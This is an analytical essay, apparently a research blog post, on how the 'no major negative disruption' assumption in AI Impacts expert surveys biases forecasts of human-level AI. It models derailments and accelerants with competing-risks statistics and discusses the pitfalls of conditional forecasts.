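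Testing the question in interviews could have revealed the problem earlier. Grace and colleagues developed the 2016 questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers, but their paper reports nothing from those interviews about disruption. They tested the new questions for the 2023 survey in the same way, but the clause was already in use, so those interviews may not have covered it.

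### Is a vague clause good enough?

Survey designers have decent reasons to keep the clause short. Busy researchers ignore long questionnaires. Müller and Bostrom promised theirs would take only a few minutes, and Grace and colleagues kept the 2016 survey to 12 minutes partly so that people with strong views wouldn't be the only ones to finish it. A list of catastrophes would also distract respondents from the technical problems they know about.

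Examples can also distort answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. Lists of examples also go out of date. A list written in 2012 would probably have left out chip export controls, and respondents might have taken the omission to mean that their forecasts should account for them.

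Brevity is the weakest of these arguments. A sentence saying whether to count laws and voluntary slowdowns would take about five seconds to read, and AI Impacts mentioned jury service, which matters far less to the date. The worry about distortion is more serious, but a plain instruction about bans needn't mention odds or describe anything frightening.

The vague wording makes the forecasts hard to use. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance of a lasting ban on advanced AI and wants to adjust the 2047 date for it. The adjustment is needed if respondents assumed there would be no ban, but it counts the same risk twice if their answers already allowed for one. The published forecast is an average that most likely mixes both kinds of answer in unknown proportions, and no single correction is right for both.

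## Does the assumption also leave out events that would speed AI up?

Taken literally, the assumption doesn't leave out events that would speed AI up. The AI Impacts instruction rules out only "major negative disruption", and a government crash programme to build advanced AI isn't negative for science. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 wording was also one-sided, because it ruled out only a catastrophe that halts progress. A literal reader therefore ignores events that would delay HLMI, still counts those that would bring it forward, and gives an earlier date than they would without the assumption.

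Many respondents probably didn't read the instruction that carefully. "Human scientific activity continues" sounds like business as usual, and someone who pictures business as usual leaves out events that would speed AI up, such as a new Manhattan Project, as well as events that would slow it down. The word "human" also encourages respondents to imagine a field staffed by people. A respondent could even set aside the possibility that AI systems take over most AI research, since that is arguably no longer human scientific activity, though few can have parsed the sentence so closely.

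The two readings can give different probabilities. Suppose that a derailment stops AI in 20 of 100 equally likely futures, an accelerant speeds it up in 10, and neither happens in the other 70. By 2045, AGI exists in none of the derailed futures, 9 of the 10 accelerated ones and 35 of the 70 ordinary ones, so the unconditional probability is 44%. A literal reader excludes only the derailed futures and gets 44 out of 80, or 55%. A business-as-usual reader also excludes the accelerated futures and gets 35 out of 70, or 50%.

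If ten futures instead have a derailment and 20 have an accelerant, the unconditional chance rises to 53% and the literal reader's to 59%. The business-as-usual reader still gets 50%, which is now too low. In both cases the literal reading makes AGI look nearer than a plain forecast does, but the business-as-usual reading can be wrong in either direction, depending on which kind of surprise is more likely.

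### What the AI Impacts surveys asked about speed

The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire has a block of questions on five inputs to AI progress: researcher effort, the falling cost of computing hardware, training datasets, funding and algorithms. For each one, respondents imagined that the past decade had seen roughly half as much and estimated how much less progress there would have been. The block has no question about twice as much. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about the same five inputs, again only about halving them.

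Doubling the funding may not speed AI up in proportion to how much halving it would slow AI down. The median respondent in 2022 thought that halving the funding would have reduced progress by 35%. The same proportion in the other direction would mean about 54% more progress from doubled funding (1 ÷ 0.65). But a field can suffer badly from losing half its money and still be unable to use twice as much, because it runs short of chips or good ideas. The questions were also about the past, and no respondent had to re-estimate an HLMI date with more or less of any input.

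The surveys cover AI that speeds up research in a separate block of questions titled "Intelligence explosion". For two of the three questions, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and estimate what happens afterwards. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The third question describes a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

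An HLMI date depends on speed-ups that come before HLMI, which these questions don't isolate. Someone who takes the feedback loop seriously should expect a weaker version of it earlier, when AI can do perhaps half the work of an AI lab. The published results don't show whether respondents accounted for that in their dates.

In 2023, respondents put AI that could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper 19 years away, only about five years before HLMI, so as a group they seem to have expected AI to contribute to its own development quite late. But most of those asked said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first, so they may have thought of continued acceleration as business as usual.

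### A survey that offered $100 billion a year

A much older and smaller survey did include a question about extra funding. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, describe questioning 21 people at AGI-09, a specialist conference in Washington in March 2009. They asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing as human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. They then asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year.

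According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the extra money moved predictions by only a few years. The median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Some respondents saw a figure of $1 billion because of a typo, which makes the size of the effect even harder to judge.

Many of the 21 thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, and that money couldn't buy these breakthroughs. Several expected massive funding to slow the field by drawing scholars into administration and making money. Several also pointed out that well-funded projects built around one approach, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme, had failed. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version, reports particular scepticism about funding concentrated on a few approaches. Goertzel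 and colleagues argue that the doubts were probably sincere, since the doubters stood to gain most from the money.

The doubts now look mistaken. Funding paid for computing power, which mattered far more than most of the 21 seem to have expected. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, the same sum that served as an extreme scenario in 2009, though revenue isn't research spending. A 2026 respondent who assumes that research "continues" is therefore starting from a level of activity that would have looked like a crash programme to the people at AGI-09.

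### A war could do both

Some events would slow AI in one way and speed it up in another. For example, a war might destroy chip factories and lead governments to spend heavily on military AI. The 2022 answers allow a very rough estimate of the net effect. Suppose the chip shortage cuts progress by 60%, as respondents estimated for a much slower fall in computing costs, and doubled funding raises it by 54%. Progress would then continue at 0.4 × 1.54, or about 62%, of its normal pace.

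Even that is probably too generous, because extra money can't buy chips that nobody is making and would mostly push up the price of the remaining ones. But a war that didn't affect the chip factories could easily speed AI up overall.

Whether an event delays AI or speeds it up can also depend on the period considered. A war might set AI back for three years while factories are rebuilt, then leave behind a large military research programme that runs for decades. That war would only be a delay for someone who expects HLMI in 2028, but it could bring HLMI forward for someone who expects it in 2060.

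A literal respondent would have to work all this out before deciding whether the war was a "negative disruption". Most people would surely exclude the war, and the military spending along with it. So an instruction meant to exclude events that would derail AI progress also excludes some that would speed it up, which makes it less certain that the clause leads to earlier forecast dates.

### Forecasters have mostly expected too little

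Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI, most strikingly in mathematics, so it matters more whether respondents allowed for events that would speed it up.

In 2023, respondents estimated that AI able to solve long-standing open problems was 27 years away. The example in the question was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026, three years after the survey. Formal validation could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

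Researchers' estimates hadn't become more accurate in the meantime. Todd notes that the median estimate for such a problem was about 2054 in a December 2024 survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up that survey as "sooner than we thought".

Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026 shows that the error went well beyond mathematics prizes:

- Todd was more bullish than most forecasters, but predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.
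- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026. AI had reached 53% a year before that.
- Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.
- *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

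There are exceptions. According to Todd, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and overall progress has run at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

The earlier record is more mixed. In 2023, the Asterisk article *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's 32 milestones and judged the experts' forecasts "just right", but according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasts were 20 points too low. Most of the errors in these reviews underestimated progress, but not all of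 them were large.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a common worry about expert surveys, that they may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. If they do, even these optimists underestimated how fast AI would progress.

These misses can't be blamed on the no-disruption clause. The question about Millennium Prize problems, which produced the worst miss, didn't include the clause. The HLMI forecasts did, but they can't be scored until HLMI arrives. An allowance for disasters can't explain the miss in mathematics either, because a respondent who worried about war or a ban would have given a somewhat later date, but not one 24 years later.

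Todd's own explanation is more convincing. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, and Todd's forecasts often fell between the two. Todd also gave too little weight to the chance of further acceleration. Someone who read the clause as assuming business as usual would make much the same mistake, but Todd made it unprompted. The clause could encourage this tendency, but it may not add much if forecasters already lean that way.

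### A forecast that counts the speed-up

The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project is similar to the literal reading of the clause, but its terms are explicit. It includes the speed-up of AI research by AI and excludes only a "substantial deliberate slowdown", so it still covers wars and chip shortages, at least as worded. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

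They used several methods, which allow for different amounts of acceleration. One extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up, and gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty. Another uses their full model, which includes further automation, and keeps only the runs in which AI is already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a figure they infer from METR's estimates. This gives February 2027, which is five to seven months earlier, partly because it allows for more acceleration and partly because the full model usually starts from more capable AI.

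Even the straight line includes the help that AI gives researchers today. A reading of "human scientific activity" strict enough to exclude that help would stretch the ten months from November 2026 to September 2027 to about 17, moving the date to around April 2028. That calculation is crude, and METR's estimate of the overall speed-up is loose, since METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3-fold to threefold. Still, a seven-month delay is large for a forecast with only ten months left to run.

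The same team has also repeatedly underestimated this accelerant, although they had no instruction to ignore accelerants and had built a model of this one. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than the team expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. Even their most aggressive forecast then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. If METR is right, AI is now speeding up progress by that much.

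The one thing they exclude, a slowdown in AI development, is also what they recommend. They call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development. Assuming no slowdown makes sense for that argument, because the resulting date shows when the technology would arrive if nobody acts. But a forecast of when it will actually arrive also has to allow for the chance that governments or companies take the advice.

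## How far does the assumption move a forecast date?

A 2% annual risk of permanent derailment would turn a median 24 years away into one 38 years away, but it would move a median five years away by only about four months. The effect of a no-disruption assumption therefore depends on how far off AGI was to begin with as well as on how dangerous the world is. (The 2047 date was 24 years away when AI Impacts ran its survey in 2023.)

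Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks, meaning events that can pre-empt one another. In medicine, for example, a patient who dies of cancer can't later die of heart disease. *Tutorial in biostatistics* (Putter, Fiocco and Geskus, 2006) is a standard introduction. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) shows the size of the effect among heart failure patients in Ontario. Ignoring other causes of death, an estimated 43.0% of patients would die of cardiovascular disease within five years of entering hospital. Counting the other causes lowered the estimate to 36.8%. The higher figure describes a hypothetical case in which patients can die of nothing else, much as a no-disruption forecast describes one in which nothing can stop AI research.

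Quoting an AGI date without its "no major disruption" condition resembles a common mistake in medical research. In *Competing risks and the clinical community*, Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011) checked 50 studies from leading medical journals and found problems with competing risks in 35 of them.

The calculations below assume that AGI and derailment are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely. This is a simplification, since AI progress can raise the risk of war and regulation, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume in their forecast for 2043.

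### From yearly risks to a probability

A hazard is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Let *a* be the hazard of AGI and *d* the hazard of permanent derailment, both constant over time.

Without derailments, the chance of getting through one year without AGI is about 1 − *a*, and the chance of getting through *t* years without it is about (1 − *a*) multiplied by itself *t* times. Splitting the years into ever smaller steps turns this into exp(−*at*), where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. The disruption-removed probability of AGI by time *t* is the remainder:

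1 − exp(−*at*)

This reaches 50% when *t* = 0.693/*a*. A median of 24 years therefore needs an *a* of 0.0289, or a 2.89% chance of AGI each year.

With an added derailment risk of 2% a year, AGI arrives in about 289 of 10,000 possible futures in the first year and a derailment happens in 200, which leaves 9,511 without either. In the second year AGI arrives in 2.89% of those, or 275. Without derailments, 9,711 futures would have remained and AGI would have arrived in 281 of them. The difference is only 6 futures after two years, but it grows as derailments remove more futures in which AGI could still have arrived.

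Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) describe the same procedure for patient records in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*. For each interval, they multiply the chance that none of the events has happened yet by the risk of the event they are studying, then add up the results.

With constant hazards there is a shortcut. Either event ends the wait, so the combined hazard is *a* + *d*, and the chance that the wait has ended by time *t* is 1 − exp(−(*a* + *d*)*t*). Whenever it ends, the chance that AGI ended it is AGI's share of the combined hazard, *a*/(*a* + *d*). That share is the same in every year, so the unconditional probability of AGI by time *t* is one multiplied by the other:

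[*a*/(*a* + *d*)] · [1 − exp(−(*a* + *d*)*t*)]

Koller and colleagues give this formula for an imaginary drug trial with two causes of death.

In the example, a forecast that gives AGI a 50% chance by 2047, assuming no disruption, falls to 41% once it includes a 2% annual risk of derailment. The chance that either AGI or derailment has happened by 2047 (year 24) is 69%. AGI makes up 59% of the combined hazard, so the chance that AGI has happened first is 59% of 69%, or 41%.

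Multiplying 50% by the 62% chance of no derailment in 24 years, instead of using the formula, gives 31%. This is too low because it excludes futures in which AGI arrives before the derailment, such as AGI in year 10 and a war in year 20.

### Long timelines move much further than short ones

To find the new median, set the unconditional probability to 50% and solve for *t*:

*t* = −ln[1 − (*a* + *d*)/(2*a*)] / (*a* + *d*)

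The table applies this to three starting points. The last column shows the chance that AGI ever arrives, for a forecaster whose no-disruption median was 24 years.

| Annual risk of permanent derailment | Median was 24 years | Median was 10 years | Median was 5 years | Chance AGI ever arrives (24-year case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26 years | 10 years 4 months | 5 years 1 month | 85% |
| 1% | 29 years | 10 years 8 months | 5 years 2 months | 74% |
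| 2% | 38 years | 11 years 7 months | 5 years 4 months | 59% |
| 3% | never | 12 years 8 months | 5 years 7 months | 49% |

For small risks, the shift grows roughly with the square of the original median, so doubling the median makes the shift about four times as large. Doubling the median gives the derailment twice as long to happen. It also flattens the curve, so each lost percentage point takes longer to make up. Around the median, the 24-year curve rises about 1.4 percentage points a year, compared with about seven for the five-year curve.

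Daniel Bernoulli's work on smallpox, read to the Paris Academy of Sciences in 1760, is an early example of a median moving a long way on a flat curve. Bernoulli calculated that eliminating smallpox, which he estimated caused one death in 13, would raise life expectancy at birth by only about three years, from under 27 to almost 30. But *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002) points out that the median age at death would rise from about 11.5 to 25.5. Many people died in early childhood but few between 11 and 25, so saving a small share of the population would move the median by 14 years.

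The "never" in the table appears once *d* is as large as *a*, because a derailment is then at least as likely as AGI to come first, and the probability of AGI can't exceed 50% however long anyone waits. In the 24-year case this happens at 2.89% a year. Just below that level the median is of little use, because it moves from 50 years away at a risk of 2.5% to 74 years away at 2.8%, and nobody can estimate the risk of a derailment that precisely. The chance of AGI by year 24 changes much less, from 39% to 38%. It is therefore better to adjust a forecast for disruption by first adjusting the probability for a fixed year, and to treat the new median with caution.

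At the other extreme, a no-disruption condition hardly affects the date in a very short forecast, and matters much more to whether the event happens at all. Suppose the median is one year away, roughly where Lifland and colleagues put the Superhuman AI Researcher. A 2% annual risk of derailment would delay that median by about five days. Even a 30% risk of a permanent halt, if they thought it that likely, would delay it by only about three months, but would leave a 30% chance that the milestone never arrived.

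All these shifts are calculated as if the original date were a forecast with disruption removed. A respondent could instead have considered only the futures in which AGI arrives before any derailment. With *a* at 2.89% and *d* at 2%, the median wait for AGI in those futures is only 14 years.

If the survey's 24 years were that kind of conditional forecast, a derailment risk of just 0.5% a year would move the unconditional median to 32 years instead of 26. At any risk above about 1.4% a year, there would be no median, because the unconditional probability would never reach 50%.

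### When research stops and starts again

Most derailments needn't be permanent. Companies can rebuild chip factories, and a later government can repeal a ban. For the arithmetic, a derailment counts as permanent if it outlasts the forecast period, so a 30-year ban is permanent in a forecast for 2047.

Medical statisticians make a similar distinction. Putter and colleagues give the example of burn patients who might catch a staphylococcus infection in hospital. A patient who goes home can no longer catch it there, but could still catch it later "under completely different circumstances". To follow people after such an event, statisticians use a multi-state model, in which a person can move between conditions that carry different risks. AI research can likewise move from running to stopped and back.

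Suppose that research is certain to stop in year 10 and resume where it left off in year 15. In the 24-year forecast, the 10% date is less than four years away, so it doesn't move. The median moves from 24 to 29 years, and the 90% date from 80 to 85. If research never resumed, the probability of AGI would stay at its year-10 level of 25%.

A forecaster would normally know only that a stop might happen, so suppose instead that each year of research carries a 2% risk of a five-year stop, and that stops can recur. The 10% date then moves by less than two months, the median by a little over two years, and the 90% date by about eight years, from year 80 to year 88. Later dates move more because they leave time for more stops. Most futures have had at least one stop by year 80, but those that reach AGI in the first four years have usually had none.

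The same 2% annual risk, if the derailment were permanent, would make the median 14 years later and leave no 90% date. In this example, any annual risk of permanent derailment above about 0.32% removes the 90% date, because it leaves more than a 10% chance that AGI never comes.

For short timelines, it barely matters whether the stop is temporary. With a five-year median and a 2% annual risk of a stop, a five-year stop moves the median by four months, the same as a permanent one. A five-year stop that begins before the original median date will almost always last beyond it, so research doesn't resume in time to reduce the delay.

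That average shift is small, but an actual stop would have a large effect. A five-year stop beginning tomorrow would double the wait for someone who expects AGI in five years, but lengthen a 24-year wait by only about a fifth. People with short timelines can mostly ignore a steady 2% risk when they state a date, but they may still want a plan in case research stops.

The delay to AGI may also be shorter or longer than the disruption itself. If a ban covers only the largest training runs while chips and algorithms continue to improve, developers could catch up quickly afterward, and a five-year ban might delay AGI by two or three years. A war that scattered research teams and destroyed factories could delay it by longer than the war lasted.

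### Adding an accelerant

In the same model, an accelerant raises *a* from some year onward. Suppose the pace of research doubles after five years, about the speed-up METR estimates at Anthropic today. Each later year then contains two years' worth of progress at the old pace, so *a* rises from 2.89% to 5.78%.

The table shows the median wait with that doubling, without it, and with a 50% chance of it. In the last case, the probability for each year is the average of the probabilities in the other two cases.

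| | No derailment risk | 2% annual risk of permanent derailment |
|---|---|---|
| Pace stays the same | 24 years | 38 years |
| Pace doubles after five years | 14.5 years | 18 years |
| Even odds of doubling | 18 years | 25 years |

Faster progress brings AGI closer and also reduces the effect of derailments on the forecast date. The same 2% risk of derailment adds 14 years at the ordinary pace but less than four when the pace doubles, because there is less time for a derailment to happen before AGI arrives.

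With even odds of doubling, a literal reader of the AI Impacts clause would answer 18 years and a business-as-usual reader would answer 24. The business-as-usual answer ignores both kinds of surprise, yet it is only a year below the unconditional median of 25. Other numbers would break this near match, but the date would move far only if they were wrong in the same direction.

### Where constant hazards mislead

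A constant hazard for AGI fits the first half of the 2023 survey's published curve well, putting the 20% point in 2031, where Adamczewski marked it. It fits the second half badly, reaching 80% around 2079, while the survey's curve doesn't reach 80% until 2110. On the survey's curve, the chance of HLMI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, must therefore fall over time.

The hazard falls over time when a forecast combines fast and slow possibilities. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to AGI being fairly easy, with a hazard of 10% a year, or hard, with a hazard of 1%. The combined hazard starts at 5.5% a year. After 20 years without AGI, the easy case looks much less likely, and the combined hazard has fallen to 2.3%. Averaging the curves of people who disagree widely, as the survey did, has the same effect.

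A falling hazard makes the date more sensitive to derailments. To match the survey's 80% point, the AGI hazard has to average about 1.45% a year after 2047. If the hazard drops to that level in 2047, a 2% derailment risk moves the median to about 60 years from the survey, instead of 38. This probably overstates the shift, because the hazard would really fall gradually, but it suggests that 38 years is too low for this survey.

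It is also possible to overcorrect when a forecaster has a particular date in mind. If someone is certain that AGI will take exactly 24 years without a derailment, a derailment risk of 2% a year still leaves a 62% chance that it arrives then, so the median doesn't move. Two people with the same median can therefore need very different corrections, depending on how spread out their forecasts are.

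Tom Davidson's report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy uses a model in which the hazard can change over time. The model treats AI research as a series of attempts, each of which might produce AGI, and lowers its estimate of the odds after every failure. As Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains, if each year since 1956 is one attempt, there had been 65 failures by 2021. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system as an attempt. On that count, a year in which this computing power doubles contains about 70 attempts, so the hazard can rise even as failures accumulate. A chip shortage would then delay AGI even if nobody halted research, which a model that treats research as either "running" or "stopped" can't represent.

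Derailment risk isn't constant either. A 5% annual risk that lasts five years adds up to the same total as a 1% annual risk that lasts 25. In the 24-year case, the steady risk moves the median to 29 years, but the early one moves it to 34 because it comes before AGI has had much chance to arrive. The early risk also delays a five-year median by a year. Someone with a short timeline can safely ignore a small, steady risk, but not a crisis they expect in the next few years.

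## What changes when AI progress itself causes the disruption?

When Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, they also urged a pause, arguing that AI companies were not on track to make such a system safe and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress, thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and also wanted a pause until security and alignment were much better.

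Fast progress therefore makes a ban more likely, and it could cause other derailments too. A calculation that treats AGI and derailment as independent leaves out this link.

AI progress could also cause disruption by leading to war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival. Chip factories would be an obvious target. They think uncertainty about AGI could either increase the pressure to strike or make leaders more cautious, and they warn that the years around its arrival could be "geopolitically fraught". Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. Both dangers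 grow as AGI starts to look close.

AI could also do the damage directly, through an accident or an attacker's use of it. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as autonomous agents spread. In a December 2025 economic model of the race between the United States and China, Tan assumes that the cost of a catastrophe, which all countries share, depends on the speed of development.

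Some forecasters seem to share the assumption. In November 2025, Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022) showed a 50% risk if AGI arrived in 2025–29, 28% if it arrived in the 2030s and about 15% if it arrived later in the century. The 50% figure deserves little weight, because the page showed the same risk for 2022–24, which had already passed without AGI. The question is also about catastrophes that AGI causes, which would come too late to delay AGI's arrival.

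### A fast world and a slow world

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 50 of them AI progress is fast, and AGI would arrive by 2035 with 80% probability if nothing disrupted the research. In the other 50 progress is slow, and that probability is 20%. Disruption occurs in 40% of the fast futures and 10% of the slow ones, and it always prevents AGI by 2035.

| Number of futures | Fast | Slow | Total |
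|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| AGI by 2035 if somebody prevents every disruption | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Disruption strikes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| No disruption | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| No disruption, and AGI by 2035 | 24 | 9 | 33 |

The disruption-removed forecast is 50% (50 of 100 futures). The conditional forecast covers only the 75 futures without a disruption. AGI arrives in 33 of those, so the conditional forecast is 44%. The unconditional forecast is 33% (33 of 100 futures).

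The conditional forecast is lower than the disruption-removed one because 45 of the 75 undisrupted futures, or 60%, are slow. The absence of disruption before 2035 is therefore evidence that AI progress was slow. In the commuter's train example, the conditional figure was higher because strikes hit the mornings when the train was likely to be late anyway.

Some derailments would follow the pattern of the train strikes. Investors are more likely to abandon AI if progress disappoints them, so a funding crash would mostly happen in slow futures. If disruption hit 10% of the fast futures and 40% of the slow ones, it would still hit 25 in all, but the conditional forecast would rise to 56% and the unconditional one to 42%. An analyst therefore needs to know which derailments are likely as well as how likely they are. Bans, wars over chips and AI accidents are all more likely when progress is fast.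 These are the derailments people worry about most in 2026, so the original version of the example is probably closer to the truth.

For people with short timelines, this kind of risk also matters much more than a steady annual risk. A steady 2% annual risk of permanent derailment moves a five-year median by only about four months. But suppose every path to AGI goes through a stage that frightens governments, with a 20% chance that they then stop the research for good. This removes a fifth of the futures in which AGI would have arrived by any given year, so the unconditional forecast reaches 50% only when the disruption-removed one reaches 62.5%. If AGI's arrival has a constant hazard rate, a median of five years becomes about seven, and a median of 24 becomes 34. Both medians grow by 42%, so having a short timeline does not reduce the proportional delay.

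### "Given that" and "suppose that"

Respondents could interpret the AI Impacts instruction to "assume" that science continues without major negative disruption in two ways. They could treat the absence of disruption as a fact they have learned about the future and work out what else is probably true, in which case they should answer 44% in the example. Or they could keep their beliefs about AI as they are and imagine that someone prevents the wars and bans, in which case they should answer 50%.

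"Assume" permits both readings, because people use it both to state a condition in probability problems and to set up imaginary cases. Most respondents probably imagined a case, or did something close to it, since very few would reason that if governments never intervened, AI must have been less alarming than expected.

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues also seems to leave disruption out, although its no-slowdown condition can be read either way. Their methods extrapolate trends in research and its automation, and none accounts for governments reacting to what the AI can do.

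Even "suppose disruption were prevented" is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify how. Lobbyists might defeat a bill to ban AI, or developers might make AI so safe that nobody wants a ban. Unlike the lobbying, the extra safety work could slow AI progress.

### Why a conditional forecast isn't a forecast of effects

*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports the AI model Claude Opus 5's estimates of the probability of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. The estimates were about 62% if the United States legislated a pause on frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it didn't. In the model's forecast, a pause had only a 1.5% chance of passing and would almost certainly need some shock to push it through. The shock would account for both the damage and the law, so the estimates don't imply that a pause would itself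 make such an event nearly eight times as likely.

Bloggers and economists have argued about this problem in prediction markets for years. In a conditional market, bets are cancelled unless a stated event happens, so the price estimates the probability of an outcome given that event. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, describes a case in which the winner of a presidential election has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack, yet the risk is 1/3 given that Hillary Clinton wins and 1/4 given that Jeb Bush does. A voter who mistook this difference for an effect of who wins would choose Bush for no reason.

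The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, found a real example from 2022. A play-money market implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought the obvious explanation, escalation, was probably right. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and therefore more likely to take other dangerous steps.

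Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* carefully describes forecasts as applying "in a world where" something happens, but it also calls the pairs a step towards understanding the "impact" of events and policies, which invites people to read them causally. A similar problem affects the advice in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* to ask how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. If forecasters give ordinary conditional answers, part of the difference between their timelines for two scenarios will come from whatever caused each scenario.

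The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using conditional markets to make policy decisions, thinks that critics exaggerate the problem. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that the bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then comes out, and somebody then uses that information to decide. His remedy is to let people with inside knowledge trade, and to decide immediately after the price is set. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a market would have approved, since a random decision reveals nothing about the world. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* takes randomisation further by having the decision-maker cancel the bets 99.9% of the time and otherwise choose at random, so that traders have to forecast the effects of the choice.

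These replies work well for a company deciding whether to replace its chief executive, but they don't solve the problem for AGI forecasts. Researchers answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023, evidence about AI has been coming out ever since, and governments will use it to decide whether to intervene. Hanson says to avoid exactly this order of events. Randomisation doesn't help either because, as a commenter on *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* points out, it works only for people who agree to take part, and no government will decide at random whether to start a war.

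FutureSearch's partial remedy is to tell its AI forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision. This works best when a single decision-maker, such as a grant-maker, supplies the context, decides soon and can't easily reverse the choice. It doesn't suit a condition like thirty years without a major disruption, because nobody decides whether that happens.

When AI progress can cause the disruption, one good argument for conditional forecasts is that an unconditional forecast can make itself wrong. For example, a prominent forecast of imminent AGI might frighten governments into a pause. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that when a forecast affects its own outcome, there may be no correct forecast to give, and that forecasting each case separately can solve the problem. A forecaster could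 give one date with a pause and another without, and stand by both whatever governments do. But only the date for the case that occurs can be checked.

### Why the record can't settle it

More data would not necessarily show how AGI and derailment depend on each other. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved this for laboratory animals exposed to several causes of death. Each animal has a potential age of death for each cause, the age at which it would die if that were the only risk. An experimenter sees only the earliest of these ages and its cause. For any such record, however large, there is a model with independent risks that fits it perfectly. Models with dependent risks can fit the same record equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that the risks are independent.

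The error can be very large. In one hypothetical case with two linked diseases, an animal exposed only to the first has a 61% chance of surviving to a certain age. Someone who analysed the deaths correctly but assumed the diseases were independent would calculate 17%.

In the two-world example, suppose an observer could watch all 100 futures and record only what came first. By 2035 the observer would have recorded AGI in 33, disruption in 25 and neither in 42. These counts are consistent with a mix of fast and slow worlds, in which preventing every disruption would raise the chance of AGI by 2035 to 50%. They are equally consistent with disruption striking at random, in which case preventing it would raise the chance only to 44%. The chance without disruption could be anywhere from 33%, if none of the 25 disrupted futures would otherwise have had AGI by 2035, to 58%, if all of them would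 have.

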